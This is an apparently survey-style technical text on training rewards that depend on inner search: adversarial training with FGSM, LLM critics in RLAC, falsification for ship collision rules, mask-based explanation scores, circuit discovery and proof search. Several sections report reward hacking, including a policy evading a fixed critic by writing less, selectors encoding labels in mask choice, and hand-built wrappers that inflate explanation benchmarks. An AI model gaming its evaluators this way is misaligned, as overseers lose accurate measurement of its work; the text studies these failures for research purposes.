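The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point within the limit, so that the gradient isn't always taken at the same place. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite experiments in which this raised the largest limit that FGSM training could handle without collapsing from 6 to 9 on the 255-point scale. They extended the range to 11 by letting the final image go slightly beyond the limit. Other methods change the step length. *SORA* (2026) describes one that sets it for each image according to how similar the starting noise is to the gradient.

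A second approach penalizes curvature so that the one-step attack remains a good solver. Gradient alignment does this by penalizing a network whose gradients point in different directions at neighbouring points. One of Vivek and Babu's penalties grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the FGSM image and for one from a many-step attack.

Tramèr and colleagues instead added training images altered to fool a fixed set of other, ordinary classifiers. The network being trained has no influence on these images, so it can't make them weaker. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the weights. But the images aren't the worst cases for the network being trained, and Vivek and Babu note that networks trained this way are still vulnerable to many-step attacks that use the network's own gradients.

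Wang and colleagues reuse attacks from the previous epoch. The more confidently the network labels the new attacked image correctly, the more weight the old one gets, so training relies less on the current attack when that attack stops fooling the network. They trained a large network ten times with each of several methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and counted how many runs collapsed. The table lists these counts alongside CIFAR-100 accuracies from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which tested over twenty methods on a smaller network under one protocol. The accuracies are under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

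| Training attack | Collapsed runs, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10 of 10 | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| FGSM, random start | 10 of 10 | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 9 of 10 | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| FGSM, mixed with earlier attacks | 0 of 10 | 48.5% | 20.0% |
| PGD, averaged weights | not counted | 50.5% | 26.9% |

Plain FGSM gets 37% on CIFAR-10 only because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images, which in effect uses a stronger solver to choose when to stop training. The method that never collapsed did worse on CIFAR-100 than gradient alignment, which collapsed nine times out of ten. The two studies used different networks and settings, but avoiding collapse clearly doesn't guarantee robustness.

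The best one-step methods come close to PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the one-step method NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 in about 40% of PGD's training time, but it reached only 14% on CIFAR-100. Results also vary by chance between runs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training with both a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs still collapsed in one run out of three.

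Pan's own remedy tries to reverse a collapse once it starts. Training keeps a running average of the weights and measures accuracy against PGD-10 once per epoch. If that accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best, training resets the weights to the average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset and none did with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.5%, level with PGD. When the threshold was 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, after the average had also deteriorated, and finished at 8% accuracy. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

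The reset is possible because a stronger solver occasionally checks the network, while a weaker one supplies the training signal. The checking solver has to be strong enough to detect a loss of robustness. In Pan's collapsing run, accuracy against a three-step version of PGD rose to 86% as accuracy against PGD-10 fell. Even PGD-10 isn't always enough, since one of Pan's runs kept a high score against it on held-out images after losing its robustness on test images. Similarly, in Pan and Yao's results, a method called ELLE averaged 47% against 50-step PGD but 32% under AutoAttack. Given the spread of its three runs, at least one must have scored above 34% on the first measure and below 20% on the second.

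### Critics that search for errors in text and code

Gradient attacks rely on small changes, such as adjusting a colour value to get another valid image. They don't carry over directly to language models because a word can't be changed by a small amount. *RLAC* instead uses a second language model, the critic, as the solver. The critic names one requirement that the output probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does.

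As with programs and their inputs, the true reward of an output $x$ that must meet every requirement $y$ is the minimum of $f(x,y)$, which is 1 for a requirement it meets and 0 for one it violates. The same minimum can be taken over critics instead:

$$\min_y f(x,y)=\min_q\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x,y)\big]$$

In the last expression, the critic $q$ is a probability distribution over the requirements it might propose after reading $x$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, and a critic reaches that value by always proposing a violated requirement when there is one. Training a policy against the best possible critic is therefore equivalent to checking every requirement.

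The equivalence holds only if the critic is optimal on every output. Suppose a real critic finds a genuine violation in a flawed output with probability $h$. The flawed output then receives an average reward of $1-h$, and a flawless one receives 1, so fixing the flaw raises the policy's average reward by $h$. If $h$ is 0.6 for one kind of mistake and 0.1 for another, the policy gains 0.5 by replacing the first kind with the second and only 0.1 more by making no mistake.

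To train biography writers, Wu and colleagues sampled ten outputs per prompt from the policy and four proposals per output from the critic. They trained both models with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The policy's better outputs are those that passed their check, and the critic's are proposals that exposed a real violation. Critics can exploit rewards too, for example by attributing a false statement to a biography that doesn't contain it. The validator therefore first confirms that the statement appears in the sentence the critic named, and only then checks it against Wikipedia.

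The validator's fact-checking component comes from FactScore, which measures the share of statements in a text that are true. The policy scored slightly higher on this measure than one trained by checking every statement, and its training used far fewer checks. Its score was higher because it made fewer false statements, 3.0 per eight-sentence biography instead of 3.8. It also made slightly fewer true ones, 24.3 instead of 25.1. Because FactScore supplied both the training checks and the final scores, consistent errors in FactScore would not show up in this comparison.

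The gains for code are smaller but were measured on independent tests. Averaged over standard programming benchmarks, the policy scored 53.2 when it started from a base model and 56.6 from an instruction-tuned one, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for training on the dataset's fixed tests. Wu and colleagues ran about 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed-test method, and used 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 problems.

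The training data for code had no reference solutions, so the validator compared each program's output with that of a solution written by another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues kept only solutions that did well on the dataset's tests, but those tests can be incomplete, and a critic searches for the unusual inputs they leave out. If the reference is wrong on such an input, a correct program loses its reward, and a better critic would trigger this specification error more often. In one of the two experiments, the policy also started as the same model that wrote the references, so the policy and the references may well share mistakes, which this validator can't detect.

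### Fixed and co-trained critics

Wu and colleagues also tried a critic whose weights stayed fixed while the policy trained. In the code experiment, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. They report that the fixed critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and that the policy avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the policy went from 91.5% before training to 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the co-trained one. Those final scores differ by only two problems, so the fall in detection is better evidence.

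The biographies are harder to interpret. With a smaller model, the fixed critic led to the higher FactScore, 0.825 against 0.817.

| Critic | True statements | False statements | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The policy trained with the fixed critic wrote less. Wu and colleagues conclude that it evaded the critic without becoming more accurate. Part of this conclusion is well supported. During training, about 81% of the fixed critic's proposals were true statements, compared with about 60% of the co-trained critic's. The share of false statements in the final biographies was nearly the same for both, so the fixed critic seems to have been much worse at finding them.

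But a perfect critic would also reward saying less, because a biography with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong, and an empty one has none. Part of the problem is therefore the specification, which requires that nothing be false but doesn't set how much the text should contain. The policy trained with the fixed critic also made far fewer false statements than before training, which is at least some of what the trainers wanted.

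Co-training changes how the critic searches. FGSM also responds to the current network, since it takes new gradients for every batch, but it always follows the same one-step procedure, which training exploited. A critic that learns from its failures can in principle stop making the same omissions, but it can only learn from violations that it sometimes finds. If it never proposes a certain kind of test, it never gets a reward for one, so it keeps missing the policy's bugs of that kind.

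Co-training also depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, FactScore ended at 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Early in the main biography experiment, before the critic had learned to find obvious errors, the policy's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641.

A search can also look for faults in the specification. *RubricArmor* (2026) starts with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers, and uses language models to construct answers that satisfy the rubric but fail the task. A separate step confirms that each answer is defective. Other steps then revise the rubric until it gives that answer a lower score, and the search begins again on the new version. A stronger critic can't address faults in the rubric, because a critic only checks outputs against existing requirements.

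### Searching for situations that break a rule

When a policy must follow a precise rule about behaviour, a search can measure how close it comes to breaking the rule. Engineers call a search for violations "falsification". *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a simulated ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions.

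They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and by when. For example, if another ship is on a crossing course for long enough, the ship that has to give way must change course within a set time. Each formula also yields a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the ship obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it, and whose size measures by how much.

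The inner problem is to steer a second ship to minimize this number while the policy stays fixed. The second ship must itself follow the rules, so that it can't force a violation. The solver gets up to 320 attempts per scenario. Each scenario then goes into a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on it until newer scenarios replace it. A formula computes the penalty for breaking a rule from the ships' paths, so the penalty, unlike a critic's verdict, needs no search. The search only chooses the situations in which the policy is scored, as FGSM chooses the images.

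A rule of the form "if there is an encounter, give way" has an obvious loophole, because a ship that never has an encounter never breaks it. Müller and colleagues therefore made the solver bring about an encounter first, and only then look for a violation. They also reported compliance separately for scenarios in which an encounter took place. They compared an ordinary policy, trained on random scenarios, with policies trained on scenarios from three different search algorithms:

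| | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| *Random scenarios* | | |
| Obeyed the rules, all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Had an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Obeyed the rules, given an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| *Scenarios found by the searches* | | |
| Had an encounter | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Obeyed the rules, given an encounter | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

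The policies look almost identical in the first row because most random scenarios contain no encounter. Among those that do, falsification halved the rate of violations. This improvement appears in scenarios that no search produced, and it hardly depends on the search algorithm. This suggests that the policies learned to follow the rules and not just to handle one solver's scenarios. The lower encounter rate in the last part of the table leaves some doubt, since a policy can also avoid violations by staying away from other ships.

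However, the ships reached their destination much less often. The solver searched only for rule violations, so the training scenarios made the rules hard to follow, and the policies learned to make wide evasive turns. Some of the decline may also be due to the training settings, which Müller and colleagues tuned for the ordinary policy and reused for the others.

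## Rewards from learned masks

A mask switches off parts of an input or a network, such as pixels, words or the connections inside a network. To learn a mask, a solver looks for the smallest set of parts whose removal changes a model's output, or the smallest set that preserves the output when everything else is off. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats masks over inputs and over network components as one family of methods.

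A small mask that preserves a model's answer seems to show which parts of the input the model relied on, so the mask's size or score is a natural reward for being explainable. But the solver has to test the model on inputs with parts missing, and such inputs are rare in training. Most of the problems below come from how models behave on these inputs.

### The objective

Take a classifier that gives image $x$ a score $p_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for class $c$. A mask $y$ gives each pixel $u$ a number from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Write $\Phi(x,y)$ for the image after the removal. Fong and Vedaldi define a deletion version and a preservation version of the problem:

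$$\text{deletion:}\;\min_y\;\lambda\sum_u\big(1-y(u)\big)+p_c\big(\Phi(x,y)\big)\qquad\text{preservation:}\;\min_y\;\lambda\sum_u y(u)-p_c\big(\Phi(x,y)\big)$$

The sum is the size term, which counts the removed pixels in the deletion version and the kept pixels in the preservation version. The score $p_c$ is the fidelity term, which measures whether the mask has the intended effect. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much change in the score offsets one pixel.

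To train a classifier whose decisions depend on small, identifiable regions, trainers could run the preservation search on each image and use the negative of the value the search reaches as the reward. A weak solver can only make this reward too low, but the reward can still be too high if the inner problem has solutions that don't explain the classifier's decision.

Trainers can also have a policy propose masks and reward it by how well each mask scores on the objective. Scoring a mask takes no search, because the policy is itself an amortized solver for the mask problem. Several of the experiments below work this way, and they show which masks training finds when it strongly optimizes the score.

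### Artifacts in the sky

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something else. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur. In one photograph, a constant-colour mask that was supposed to delete a pole left it intact and produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, and the classifier stopped recognizing the image. In another, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. These are adversarial examples, found by a search with different limits on what it may change.

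The sky mask is a good solution to the problem as stated, since it is small and lowers the score. A stronger solver would find more masks like it, so the fault is a specification error, not a solver gap. Used as a training reward, the deletion version could make a classifier worse. A classifier that is easier to fool has smaller deletion masks, because a few well-placed changes destroy any of its predictions. This is only a prediction from the objective, since Fong and Vedaldi trained no policy on their score.

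Their fixes all restrict the mask so that it can't draw fine patterns:

- Blur replaces the constant colour and the noise, because it creates fewer sharp edges.
- The solver sets the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, which is then enlarged eight times and smoothed.
- A smoothness term penalizes differences between neighbouring cells.
- Random shifts of a few pixels during the search mean that the mask has to work on average and can't depend on exact positions.

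With these changes the deletion objective becomes

$$f(x,y)=\lambda_1\sum_u\big(1-y(u)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla y(u)\|_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[p_c(\Phi(x_\tau,y))\big]$$

where $\nabla y(u)$ is the change in the mask between neighbouring cells and $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by $\tau$. They set $\beta$ to 3, so one abrupt jump costs more than several small steps. The smoothness term probably wasn't the main cure. Fong and Vedaldi list the same size and smoothness weights for the sky example as for their final method, which leaves the blur, the coarse grid and the shifts to explain most of the difference.

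Masks have the advantage that anyone can test them by editing the image. In a photograph of a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper as important, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the classifier's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Answers encoded in masks

Running 300 gradient steps for every image is slow, so later methods train a network, the selector, to output a mask in one pass. L2X and INVASE, two popular methods of this kind, also replace the original classifier. It never saw masked images in training, so they train a second network, the predictor, to guess the label from the masked image. Both networks maximize the same objective:

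$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c\mid \text{masked }x)-\lambda\cdot\text{size of mask}\big]$$

Here $q$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label. The selector is the policy, its mask is the sample, and the bracketed expression is the reward. INVASE trains its selector with the same kind of gradient estimate as REINFORCE. L2X fixes the number of selected pixels in advance instead of penalizing it.

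Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this reward has a serious loophole. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the image itself and encode the answer in its choice of pixels. For example, it might reveal one pixel for every 0 and a different one for every 1. The predictor then learns which position stands for which digit, and the value of the pixel doesn't matter. When Jethani and colleagues limited L2X to one pixel per image, it classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels.

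A selector and predictor trained together share one objective, so training does not discourage the predictor from using a private code that helps both. In *RLAC*, by contrast, the critic earns its reward when the policy fails.

Jethani and colleagues proved that the code is the best solution, not an accident of training. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with the number of features selected. Under these conditions, the best joint solution never selects more than one feature. The proof assigns each class a different feature to represent it. When the input does not fully determine the label, combinations of features can encode how uncertain the prediction should be, since even a modest number of features allows a very large number of masks.

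Another lemma concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death, but when the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to reveal, without revealing the level itself. The choice of scan encodes whether the level was abnormal, so the best joint solution omits troponin even though it matters for every patient.

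Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which one input determines which of the other inputs produce the label. L2X, INVASE and a third jointly trained method selected that input for only 24% to 62% of the examples. In theory, they would never select it. The researchers say L2X did so because it sometimes had selections to spare, and INVASE because its training hadn't fully optimized the objective. Better optimization would therefore have made the explanations worse.

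### A predictor trained on random masks

Training the predictor on masks that carry no information about the label fixes this problem. Each feature of a training image is kept with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the predictor learns to guess the label from the features that remain. It has to use the values of the kept pixels because it can't infer the label from which pixels were kept. In principle, such a predictor learns the true probability of each label given any subset of features.

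Jethani and colleagues used this idea twice. EVAL-X is a predictor trained on random masks that scores the masks of any selector. REAL-X is a selector trained with such a predictor as the source of its reward. As a control they built BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's optimization method but trains the predictor on the selector's own masks. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%, the results were:

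| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An earlier way to check explanations was to train a new predictor on a selector's masks. This check would have missed the problem, because the new predictor could learn the same code.

The table somewhat favours REAL-X, because EVAL-X and REAL-X's own predictor are trained the same way. In a more independent test, two radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

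REAL-X also lost 7 points on the digits when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. Some of that loss may come from the selector exploiting errors specific to the predictor it trained against, which random masks don't prevent. On the artificial data, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE and BASE-X.

### Higher scores without better explanations

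In REAL-X, the model being explained stays fixed and training changes only the masks. If the reward is instead used to train the model being explained, training can also raise the reward by changing how the model responds to masked inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how much this can raise explanation scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, though they built their exploits by hand rather than training a policy on the scores.

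They studied two standard scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. Let $p(x)$ be the model's confidence in its predicted label for text $x$, let $e$ be the highlighted words and let $x\setminus e$ be the text without them:

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(e)-p(x),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus e)$$

Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone support the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if the prediction fails without them. Sufficiency corresponds to the preservation version of the mask problem and comprehensiveness to the deletion version. The sum of the two scores can't exceed 1.

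A list of highlighted words doesn't look like a review, and neither does a review with its key words cut out. Hsia and colleagues therefore trained a detector to recognize which kind of input the model had received, and wrapped it around an existing classifier:

1. If the input is an ordinary text, return the classifier's usual answer.
2. If it contains only highlighted words for some label, return that label with a confidence of 1.
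3. If it is a text with the highlighted words for some label removed, return a confidence of 0 for that label.

With a perfect detector, the two scores reach their maximum sum while predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. With the real detector, comprehensiveness on movie reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on the model's attention, and the classifier's performance on the original reviews did not change. Highlighting words at random scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that LIME, the best ordinary method tested, scored without it.

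If training exploits whatever is easier than real improvement, this is close to the worst case. Ordinary training barely constrains how a model responds to a review with 10% of its words missing, so a model can change those responses without becoming less accurate. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning would find this trick. The wrapper needed a detector trained for the purpose, although a large language model could presumably recognize text with missing words without one.

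Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X. They counted how often each word in the training reviews appeared under each label. For each review, they then took the classifier's prediction and highlighted the words most typical of that label, without looking at how the classifier had reached its prediction. With 100 highlighted words, EVAL-X recovered the correct label 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. With 10 words, it recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time.

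It is debatable whether this counts as encoding. The words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X was designed to test whether the selected features predict the label, not which features the classifier used. So the exploit shows that EVAL-X does not measure faithfulness to a model, but it is less damaging to EVAL-X's original purpose.

Their other method is harder to excuse. With access to the evaluator, they could search the review for any single word that made the evaluator output the desired label. Without access, they trained four evaluators with different random seeds and selected words by combining their votes. At 100 words, an evaluator not used in the selection recovered the label 91.0% of the time. Keeping the evaluator's weights secret therefore gave little protection, because anyone with the training data could build a similar evaluator.

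In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli and colleagues (2024) later proved that EVAL-X doesn't always rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They define an explanation as encoding if the choice of features still carries information about the label once the values of those features are known. They constructed a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks the two kinds correctly. They also used it to examine explanations that a language model wrote for a sentiment task, and found encoding even when the prompt asked for explanations without it.

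### Dividing a reward among tokens

Masks can also divide an existing reward among the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. A reward model usually gives one number for a language model's whole response, and the policy receives it at the last token, with no indication of which tokens contributed to it. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) spreads the number over the response by fitting a small regression to each response, and trains policies on the resulting token rewards.

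The regression switches tokens on and off and records how the reward model's score changes. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and let $R(z)$ be the reward model's score for the masked response. The inner problem is to fit

$$R(z)\approx\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$$

over many masks $z$, so that $\phi_i$ estimates how much token $i$ contributes. LIME and SHAP are two methods of this form that weight the masks differently. Koo and colleagues then turn the $\phi_i$ into positive shares $a_i$ that add up to 1. Token $i$ receives $w_1a_iR$, and the last token also receives $w_2R$, where $R$ is the score of the complete response and $w_1+w_2=1$.

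The tokens' rewards therefore always add up to $R$, so a badly fitted regression can misplace credit within a response but can't change how the total rewards of different responses compare. Koo and colleagues give a proof that the best policy stays the same, based on a known result about this kind of reward shaping. Few rewards with an inner problem have such a safeguard. It doesn't guarantee sensible credit, though. When $R$ is negative, the formula as written gives the largest penalty to the most helpful token.

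The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each policy's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, for policies trained on two datasets. The weights in the tuned rows come from a search over 25 short training runs.

| How the reward is divided | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| By the reward model's attention | 51.4% | 61.4% |
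| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME did better than the undivided reward on both datasets, but SHAP alone did worse on one of them. Adding attention to the mixture lowered performance, even though the search could have given attention no weight. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few trials. The results are evidence that dividing the reward can speed up learning, but they don't establish that the shares are correct, because a policy can benefit from more frequent feedback even if the feedback is only roughly right.

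### Circuits as masks

Learning a mask over a network's connections is a way to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce some behaviour. In a common example, a language model has to complete "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a book to" with "Alice". Researchers have studied this task most in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 32,000 connections between its components.

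To test a circuit, they run the model on the sentence but overwrite every connection outside the circuit, often with its value from a similar sentence that has a different answer. They then compare the output with that of the intact model. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used this test as a reward. The policy starts with 3,000 connections that a cheaper method has picked as promising, and removes them in steps until it chooses to stop. Faithfulness is

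$$F=1-\frac{D}{D_{\text{cut}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the intact model's, and $D_{\text{cut}}$ is the same distance with every connection cut. A circuit with $k$ connections is worth

$$w\Big(1-\frac{k}{3000}\Big)-\lambda\max(0,\tau-F)$$

and each step's reward is the change in this value. The policy gains by removing connections until faithfulness falls below the target $\tau$, at which point a large penalty sets in. As with the selectors, the policy is the solver here, and the reward itself takes one run of the model and no search.

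Khadka trained one policy on twelve variants of three behaviours, then applied it to seven new behaviours without further training. For six of these, earlier researchers had identified 44 important components by hand, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them. Removing a circuit from the model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size didn't reproduce it. These checks count against the idea that the policy had only learned to exploit the reward. However, the count of 42 is weaker evidence than it seems, because circuits with 480 to 1,175 connections among only 158 components would include many important ones by size alone.

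The comparison with other solvers matters more to anyone who wants to reward a network for small circuits. The table gives the number of connections in the smallest circuit each method found with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. ACDC tests connections one at a time, and the greedy method adds them in order of estimated importance. Khadka's policy had some extra training for the last three behaviours.

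| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy | Khadka's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Choosing a later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | none within 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

The policy's circuit for the Alice and Bob task is at least five times larger than necessary, since ACDC finds one that much smaller. The solvers also rank the tasks differently by circuit size. ACDC finds a smaller circuit for the simple syllogism than for the Alice and Bob task, while the greedy method finds a circuit for the Alice and Bob task but none for the syllogism. Different solvers would therefore push a network rewarded for small circuits in different directions.

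### Whether a good circuit is the real mechanism

Even the smallest faithful circuit may not be how the network normally produces its answer. Two studies from 2026 examine this, but they studied only the score and did not train a policy on it.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to learn masks over GPT-2's connections. Their objective rewards the circuit for doing the task with every other connection set to zero. It also penalizes size and requires the rest of the network to fail without the circuit. To see whether the solution was unique, they added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For the Alice and Bob task, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every answer right. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either.

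The penalty wasn't the main cause. Twenty runs without it, differing only in their random starting points, produced circuits that averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 connections appeared in all twenty circuits. How much the circuits overlap also depends on the fidelity term. With another mask-learning method, the least similar pair overlapped by 34% when circuits had to match the model's predictions for every possible next word, but by only 6% when they just had to get the task right.

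Chen and colleagues conclude that a network contains many different mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. A more sceptical reading is that a search over 32,000 switches can assemble a working circuit that the intact network doesn't use, much as Fong and Vedaldi's solver found patterns in the sky. The remaining network's failure can't rule this out, because the search explicitly optimized for that failure.

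Some of their results also suggest that the circuits share a core. The 11 connections common to twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty get over 90% of the answers right by themselves, and three of them get 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited those three, their method could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy for the whole task. They argue that the three still aren't essential, since good circuits without them exist for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately. Either way, size is a risky reward because it depends heavily on the accuracy required and on how hard the solver prunes. The learned masks kept around 900 connections when 11 were enough for slightly lower accuracy.

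A mask fitted to a single sentence is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a ten-connection circuit can agree with the full model on one input by coincidence. Adding connections may make the circuit match the model better overall but worse on that input, so a reward computed from one input could fall as the circuit improves.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They compared circuits found by four standard methods for four language-model tasks. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts and, on 100 others, how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, for the task about years, a correct answer. The circuit that scored as more faithful was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on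 the method.

Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse, and some of that difference is probably noise, since the test used 100 prompts. The errors grew when the missing connections were set to zero instead of to values from other prompts. In one set of circuits, which Geng and colleagues made by editing a known circuit for the task about years, the error rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the wrongly preferred circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

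They argue that overwriting the rest of the network changes the inputs to the circuit. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the replacement values, even if it is no closer to what the network normally does. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original values outside the circuits. Trying up to 50 restorations per pair, they reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and the reversals held on new prompts. This shows that a suitable restoration usually exists, but a training reward would need a rule for finding one without already knowing which circuit is better, and the experiment doesn't provide one.

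## Rewards from proof attempts

Researchers can agree much more easily on whether a formal proof is correct than on whether a network really uses a particular circuit, even after testing the circuit in many ways. The author of a formal proof writes the statement and the proof in a language with exact rules, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

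In Lean, someone has to write the whole proof, and the checker only inspects it. Verification languages such as Dafny automate more of the work. A programmer writes a program and its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. An automatic prover called an SMT solver then searches for a proof that the program meets the specification. Where the solver can't find a proof, the programmer adds hints, commonly loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

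Computing the reward requires solving an inner problem when the policy writes only a theorem, or a program with some hints, and a solver has to search for the proof. If the policy writes a finished Lean proof, scoring it takes no search.

An accepted proof shows that a statement is true, but a failed attempt shows only that this prover failed with this budget. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 12,289 statements modelled on Lean's mathematics library. They classed 3,776 of them as non-trivial because they were well formed and new, and aesop, an automatic proof tool, couldn't prove them. They point out that the truth of such a statement remains undetermined. It may be false or just need a better prover.

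A prover can sometimes show that a statement is unprovable by proving its negation. When Bailey and colleagues prepared problems for their self-play experiment, they had a prover try each statement and its negation eight times, and they discarded every statement whose negation it proved. Many statements were still neither proved nor disproved. The researchers drew 5,000 of the remaining problems at random, asked a language model which were unprovable, and dropped the 1,677 it flagged. The model's judgments weren't backed by proofs, so some of the 3,323 problems they kept may also be unprovable.

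### Conjecturers and provers

A prover learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. One remedy is to train a second model, the conjecturer, to pose statements that the prover can prove, but only with difficulty. The conjecturer is the policy, and the prover is the solver. As the prover improves, the conjecturer must pose harder statements.

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system of this kind called Minimo. It starts with a randomly initialized network and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The same network writes the conjectures and guides the proof search. Each round has four steps:

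1. The network writes 200 conjectures. At each point it can choose only symbols that continue a valid statement, so even an untrained network writes well-formed ones.
2. A tree search tries to prove each conjecture, with a budget of 1,000 expansions.
3. Minimo measures the difficulty of each proved statement by how improbable its proof is under the current network. It labels the hardest 10% "hard" and the easiest 50% "trivial".
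4. The network trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements. In the next round, Minimo asks it for hard ones.

Minimo uses the search result as a training label instead of a reward, but it also gets little information from a failed search. The prover solved only 10 to 20% of the conjectures in the initial batches. For the rest, the search timed out, which doesn't show whether the conjecture was false or just too hard for the prover.

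Poesia and colleagues recovered some information from failed proof searches. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, so they relabelled that part of the search as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Relabelling supplied hundreds of new true statements. Without it, the conjecturer soon posed only easy statements, as one would expect when only successful searches count, but with it the conjectures kept getting harder over five rounds. The prover also improved on two sets of problems it had not trained on: 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten levels of a game that teaches Lean.

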